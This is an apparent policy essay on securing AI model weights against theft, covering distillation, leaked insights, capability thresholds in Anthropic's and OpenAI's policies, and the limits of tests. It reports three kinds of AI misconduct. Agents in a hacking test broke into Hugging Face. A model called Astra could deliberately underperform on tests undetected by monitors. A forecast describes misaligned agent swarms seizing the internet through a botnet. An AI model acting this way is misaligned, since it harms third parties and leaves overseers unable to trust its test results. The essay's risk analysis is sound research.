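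Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how many months distillation saves them. To measure this directly, researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In July, Anthropic said that distillation can bring Chinese developers "within a few months" of the American frontier but cannot make them equal. The measured lags are consistent with this, but skilled Chinese researchers could have produced the same lags without distillation.

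Weight security does not stop distillation, which can begin once a model is released. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A rival that takes four months to distil it would catch up in August, while a rival working alone would need until the following January. Distillation therefore cuts the period in which guarding the weights helps from twelve months to seven. If the company blocked distillation or never released the model, guarding the weights would help for the full twelve months.

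Blocking this copying is hard because many customers use American models through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promises not to share their questions or the answers with the developer. A copier can also spread the work over several such services, so that each sees only part of it.

### Whether distillation can copy a withheld ability

A model trained by distillation learns to imitate another model's answers, so it can't imitate answers it never sees. Because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and filtered its later public models, a copier had little chance to collect examples of exploit-building. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. A model trained on answers from filtered American models would gain their general programming skill but not the exploit-building that the filters block.

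That may be right, but Kimi K3's failure to reach the top grade is weak evidence for it. In Anthropic's comparison, every model except Mythos Preview had also failed to reach it. Moonshot may also have used its limited chips on skills that customers pay for.

Distillation can still help a rival reach a withheld ability indirectly. A model can easily practise building exploits without a teacher, because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, but it needs some successes to learn from. Suppose a weak model builds a working exploit once in 10,000 attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it will most likely have no successes. If copying ordinary programming skill from a public model raises its success rate to one in 100, 1,000 attempts will produce about ten successes, and its developer can train it on those.

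GLM-5.3 shows that withholding Mythos Preview did not keep its hacking ability from rivals for long, however Zhipu AI achieved it. To find out how much distillation contributed, American developers could test GLM-5.3 on two sets of equally hard hacking tasks, one that their filters blocked and one that they allowed. If it did well only on the allowed tasks, it probably learned mostly from the filtered models. If it did equally well on both, Zhipu's own training would be the more likely source.

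### Leaked research ideas

A rival can also catch up by learning the techniques and design know-how behind the leader's model, which RAND researchers call "algorithmic insights". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are sixteen months out of date needs four times as much computing as one with the newest methods to reach the same performance.

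A stolen training method improves every model the thief trains, unlike a stolen copy of the weights. It also takes longer to give the thief the ability, because the thief has to train a model with it first. If that takes four months and the method leaks on the day the leader crosses a threshold, guarding the weights can keep the ability from the thief for only those four months.

Insights are also much harder to protect than weights, as Brundage argued. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could get insights. The experts they consulted thought the methods involving people, such as an employee talking too freely at a conference, were highly feasible even for weak attackers. At the strictest levels of protection, a company might have to limit its researchers' travel and divide them into groups that each know only part of the work.

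According to the report, a company can reasonably protect its weights much more strongly than its insights if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Near a threshold, this could be a mistake. If the new ability came from one compact idea, a spy who learned it could help his country train an equivalent model, and even perfect protection of the weights would delay that country only by the length of a training run. If the ability came from many small improvements and a very large training run, a single leak would help that country much less.

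### Independent work

Rivals also make discoveries themselves. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 too soon after Mythos Preview to have copied it. Announcing a new ability helps other developers even if the announcement gives no details, because they learn that the ability is achievable and worth pursuing.

A rival can end a thief's advantage by reaching a level that the leader passed months ago, which by then takes less computing power because methods have improved. This weakens the usual reason for expecting independent work in China to be slow, which is a lack of chips. One American chief executive told Axios that China lacked both the most advanced chips and enough data to build a competitive frontier model.

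If methods still improved at RAND's older rate, matching Mythos Preview five months later would take about 65 percent of the computing used to train it. A developer with only a tenth of the leader's computing would have to wait more than two years for better methods to make up the difference. The measured lags are far shorter. Either the best Chinese companies can put much more computing into a single model than their total spending suggests, or methods now improve faster, or distillation and leaks account for much of the companies' progress. Moonshot can evidently train very large models, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4.

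For most countries, this matters less than whether Chinese companies keep publishing their weights. By September, Iran or North Korea could download a model as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, so neither needed to build or steal one. If Zhipu AI and Moonshot kept their best models private, such countries would have to wait much longer, and stealing an American model would be worth more to them. The Chinese government might still be only five months behind, but AISI and CAISI could no longer check whether it was.

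## Whether a threshold can be identified before it is crossed

Extra security does the most good in the months around when a model crosses a threshold, but it takes time to install, so a company has to know in advance that the crossing is coming. This was easy in the lock-pick example because anyone could see that the town's locks had five pins, but nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to break into a power grid.

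### What a useful threshold needs

A threshold is useful as a warning only if a company can measure how close its models are to it and someone can explain how the measurement relates to harm. A chemistry exam is easy to mark, for instance, but a high score does not show whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The measurement also has to change early enough for people to act, and it has to be right fairly often, because a company that has halted its research for several false alarms will be slow to respond to the next alarm.

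An early warning is hard to make accurate. Suppose a company's models gain one point a month on a test and become dangerous at 200 points, and strong security takes 24 months to build. The company has to start building when its models score 176, or 173 if the test can be wrong by three points. It would be spending heavily while its models were plainly harmless, on the assumption that the trend would hold for more than two years. If it waited for a frightening demonstration, it would be more certain of the danger, but the security would be ready two years late.

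### The thresholds in company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. Its thresholds cover ordinary chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in positions of trust, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, although three months before it took effect, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking skills.

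A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and seems likely to raise it further. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

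A doubling in the rate of progress would take about four months to show clearly on Epoch's capability index. Record scores have usually landed within about two points of the trend, and if progress went from 14 points a year to 28, they would pull away from the old trend by a little over a point a month. Anthropic can declare the threshold crossed sooner if it expects a doubling, but it would be relying on judgement.

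In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI only keeps research from slowing. That makes sense for a company looking for the start of runaway self-improvement, but it is a poor measure of what a thief would gain. Suppose research would have slowed to half a unit a month without AI, but AI keeps it at one. The index would show nothing unusual, yet a rival working at half a unit could double its speed by stealing the model. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

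The recommended security also looks too weak for the stated aim. Anthropic thinks that once a model crosses the research threshold, every developer should be able to argue convincingly that stealing weights would not make even teams backed by top-tier states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly SL4, which stops only the standard operations of such states, but a model that automates AI research would presumably be a top-priority target.

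Anthropic does not promise to meet even that recommendation unilaterally. It plans to fund ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers and to keep central logs of all critical development work. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman's project AI Lab Watch pointed out that the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic promises to maintain for present models, do not cover state programmes that specifically target the company.

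Earlier versions of the policy had stricter written terms. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It replaced that approach in February 2026, arguing that less careful developers would take the lead if it slowed down alone. It still promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. Since "highly capable" means past the research threshold, the promise would not cover a model that was exceptional only at hacking.

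OpenAI has a cyber threshold for Critical, the highest level of danger in its *Preparedness Framework*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can develop working zero-day exploits, which target flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the goal.

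The definition is clearly linked to harm, but how many systems count as "many" and what counts as "hardened" are largely matters of judgement. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, even though it had beaten Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated company network. The rating can be justified because nobody was defending that network, but someone protecting a small firm with no security staff might have thought the important threshold had already been crossed.

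Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for AI research if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. This threshold is much higher than Anthropic's, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. The speed test also can't confirm that a model has crossed the threshold until months later, and a thief could have been using the model during that time.

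Stein-Perlman's comparison is useful mainly as history, but it shows how little the companies promised about security at the time. OpenAI's standard for High models sounded to him like SL2 or slightly better, and OpenAI said it would define a standard for Critical models later. Google DeepMind recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4, with SL3 for models somewhat below full automation of AI research and SL4 for models that could do the research with essentially no human involvement. It stressed that it might not follow these recommendations unless other developers did. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones.

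So none of the three had a firm commitment to stop a state that made theft a top priority, and Anthropic still has none. When OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, it listed measures such as encryption and isolated test environments but did not say which attackers these measures should stop. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was by then rewriting its framework.

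### What people saw coming before Mythos Preview

OpenAI's framework has described autonomous exploit-building as a danger since its first version in December 2023, more than two years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. That was good foresight about the kind of ability, but the definition didn't indicate when models would acquire it. Warnings that the ability was getting close came later.

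| Sign | Date | Months before Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Models first solve expert-level hacking puzzles set by AISI | April 2025 | 12 |
| OpenAI warns that coming models could help develop zero-day exploits | Between November 2025 and February 2026 | 2 to 5 |
| AISI shortens its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks | February 2026 | 2 |

The puzzles described in The Decoder test separate skills, so the first successes on them were more a reason to watch closely than a sign that models would soon carry out whole attacks. OpenAI's warning was more specific. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on similar puzzles rose from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent with a newer model in November. In February, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

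AISI had the best measurements, but they did not predict when models would be able to complete eight-hour hacking tasks. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with 80 percent reliability. At the faster of AISI's two trends, progress from 16-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks would take 23 months. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, but even a model that could handle tasks four times as long would have needed about 14 months. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more within about eight months, though six tasks are too few to show how far off the trend was. AISI had never offered the trend as a forecast, and it warns that its evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

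Companies have also treated capabilities as dangerous too early. Critics of the restrictions on Mythos Preview compared them with OpenAI's decision in 2019 that GPT-2, a far weaker model, was too dangerous to release. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running on their own. A year later, Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought that the ability, at the level first described, called for stronger protection.

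Thresholds for biological weapons have been no easier to judge. Anthropic has said that its judgement about them has become much less clear, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons to match more closely the danger it was concerned about. Even if a model can answer every written question about a pathogen, that does not show whether a student could grow the pathogen with its help. As models improve, the quick written tests can no longer rule out the danger, and the tests that would settle the question are slow.

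### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI recognised a threshold at about the time a model reached it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It began strengthening protection of the weights and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new rules.

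OpenAI was already tightening security after a separate incident in which agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later, 27 days after its "cannot rule out" statement.

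The evidence for the decision was strong. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. Because the flaws it tests might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the same part of Chrome that had become public between June and August. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

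A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate. It was right to, because working through a long list of systems would have taken more weeks. But the weights of a possibly Critical model already existed, and could have been stolen, before the company had either the warning or the stricter protection.

### How a test can miss an ability

Testers often get less out of a model than a determined user would. They may write poor instructions, or connect the model to simple software that does not help it keep track of a long job. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has required its testers to match the effort they expect from an adversary, but they cannot know which methods a large intelligence service would come up with.

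Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows that it can exploit the flaws the test covers, but the test is now too easy to show how much further its ability goes. The same happened to older hacking tests, so new ones have to be made regularly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions others that the company had retired because recent models had mastered them.

The amount of computing a model is allowed to use can by itself determine a test result. GPT-5.5 could not reliably solve one of AISI's longest hacking tasks within 2.5 million tokens, but with the same weights it solved the task on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. A company that tested with a low token limit could therefore honestly report that its model was below a threshold, even though the model would exceed it with a higher limit.

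Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model succeeds at an attack 3 percent of the time, a company that tries it ten times has a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one success, while a state that tries it 100 times has a 95 percent chance. At RAND's 2024 upper estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, 100 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost $50,000. A current frontier model may cost more to run, but hardly enough to stop a state. The state also has to be able to fail many times without serious consequences, as when it searches for an exploit on its own machines.

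A model might hide its ability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers pushed Astra to do badly on tests deliberately, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI found Astra better behaved than its predecessor in ordinary use, so this is more a warning about future tests than a reason to think Astra's results were too low.

### Crossing the line after the theft

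A thief can exploit all of these gaps. He can write better software around the stolen model, run it for longer, remove its refusals and train it further on the one skill he wants. A model that was below the threshold when it was stolen may therefore cross it later.

If a frontier model is three points short of a threshold in January and the frontier gains a point a month, the developer crosses the threshold in April. A thief whose own models are seven months behind would cross it in November, but if he steals the January model and improves it by half a point a month, he crosses in July. A developer that applied strict security only to models above the threshold would have left the January model poorly guarded, and so given him the ability four months early.

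Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a fresh assessment of its own models after six months of improvements made without a new large training run. Nobody can reassess a stolen copy. The developer can keep improving its own copy as a rough guide to how capable the stolen one might be by now, but the thief may be working on different skills.

The company in the first example should therefore allow for the thief's improvements too. If he could add three points, the weights have to be secure by the time the model reaches 197. Subtracting three more points for errors in the test and 24 for the months of building means the company has to start at 170, or 30 months before its own model becomes dangerous.

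### Warning time and building time

The two-year estimate for SL5 is uncertain. Stein-Perlman based his view that going faster than "a couple years" would be prohibitively expensive on an impression from conversations with security people. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and RAND's older estimate for some of the measures was five years. AI could shorten the work, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, but a better model does little to speed up constructing a guarded building or vetting staff.

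To have SL5 ready for Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to start in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch's index was then rising by 6 points a year, so a careful forecaster would have expected a rise of 12 points by April 2026. At the rates Epoch later measured, the trend rose by about 25 points. A rise that large would have taken four years at the old pace, so a company relying on the forecast would have thought it could wait until 2026 to begin.

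Even the earliest warning in the table would have left Anthropic a year short of the assumed two-year building time. To act on it, the company would have had to start an expensive programme because a few models had solved some difficult puzzles. If the true building time is nearer to five years, no measurement of model ability is likely to give enough notice, and a company would have to start for a more general reason, such as expecting models to become dangerous eventually.

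### Acting without a precise date

Preparing in advance makes the problem easier even if forecasts don't improve. If the company in the example did the slow work early and could turn on full protection within six months, as the SL5 Task Force wants, it could wait until 188 points to decide, instead of 170. That is 12 months before the danger instead of 30. The company would still pay for the early work, but its research would be restricted for a much shorter time.

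Some of that work is useful wherever the threshold lies. *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, gives high rankings to confidential computing, which Brundage also wanted, and to a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights. Its top priority is a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Deterrence doesn't require knowing when a threshold is coming, but it fails if the victim can't identify the thief or never notices the theft. The paper discloses that several contributors work for a company that could earn money from some of the recommendations.

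Forecasting from smaller models would give earlier warning if it worked. A developer can test a series of small models, see how quickly a skill improves, and estimate when a large one will have it. But the small models may hardly ever succeed. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Partial credit helps, as it did when sums were scored digit by digit. But this kind of forecasting assumes that the next model will be a bigger version of the last ones, and it would probably have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

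Anthropic's first policy set a fixed sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. Anthropic dropped the number in 2024 because the science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. A fixed buffer also runs out sooner as progress speeds up. If effective computing, which combines more chips with better methods, grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If it grows 81-fold a year, which is what Anthropic means by a doubled pace, the buffer lasts about five months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes, as a limit of its assessment of misaligned AI, that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale", in which case a buffer would give no protection.

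A company could instead treat a range of scores as the threshold. Suppose the danger is equally likely to begin at any score from 190 to 210, models gain a point a month, and strict security slows research by a fifth. If the company introduces strict security at 200, it is too late half the time, and on average it leaves dangerous weights poorly protected for two and a half months. If it starts at 190, it is never late, but on average it loses an extra month and a half of progress to restrictions it does not yet need. That delay seems acceptable for a company well ahead of its rivals. A company only a month ahead could lose its lead, so competitors would probably have to agree to use the same range.

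Securing every model near the threshold, including unfinished ones, guards against a thief who improves what he steals. OpenAI has done something similar with its monitoring. It now monitors all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a level below Critical, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run them. The monitors mainly look for misbehaving models but also check for data theft. OpenAI's strictest isolation and network rules apply to Astra models and other cyber work, so a thief who wanted to steal Sol and improve it would face fewer obstacles than one who wanted Astra.

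When security is late, a developer's remaining choice is to hold back the model. As a small example, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining by six weeks and that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A company that ties its schedule to the quality of its security, which it can inspect, does not need to locate the threshold. But six weeks will not produce SL5, and a developer that waited for SL5 before training anything more capable might wait for years.

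### A forecast to check in 2027

Amodei gave an unusually specific warning in September 2026. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These agents would be as misaligned as the ones in the Hugging Face incident but more capable.

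Amodei's forecast is better than most because it gives a date and describes the harm, but it lacks a test. He predicted what a swarm would be capable of, so he could still be right if no such attack happens by September 2027, since companies may have contained their agents by then. Someone should set a test before March. One possibility is to have a group of agents try, without human help, to take over most of the machines in a closed network of 10,000 with ordinary defences and keep them for a week while professionals try to remove the agents. If the best agents still fail badly in September 2027, despite plenty of computing power and several attempts, the forecast was too early. If they succeed, defenders of the real internet will want to know how long agents had already been able to do it.

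Amodei's forecast is about misaligned agents, but a thief could give a stolen model the same goal himself, perhaps with his own staff to help it with the difficult steps, so the danger from theft might begin sooner. A company that began a two-year SL5 programme on the day Amodei published the forecast would finish in September 2028, 12 to 18 months after the date he gave.
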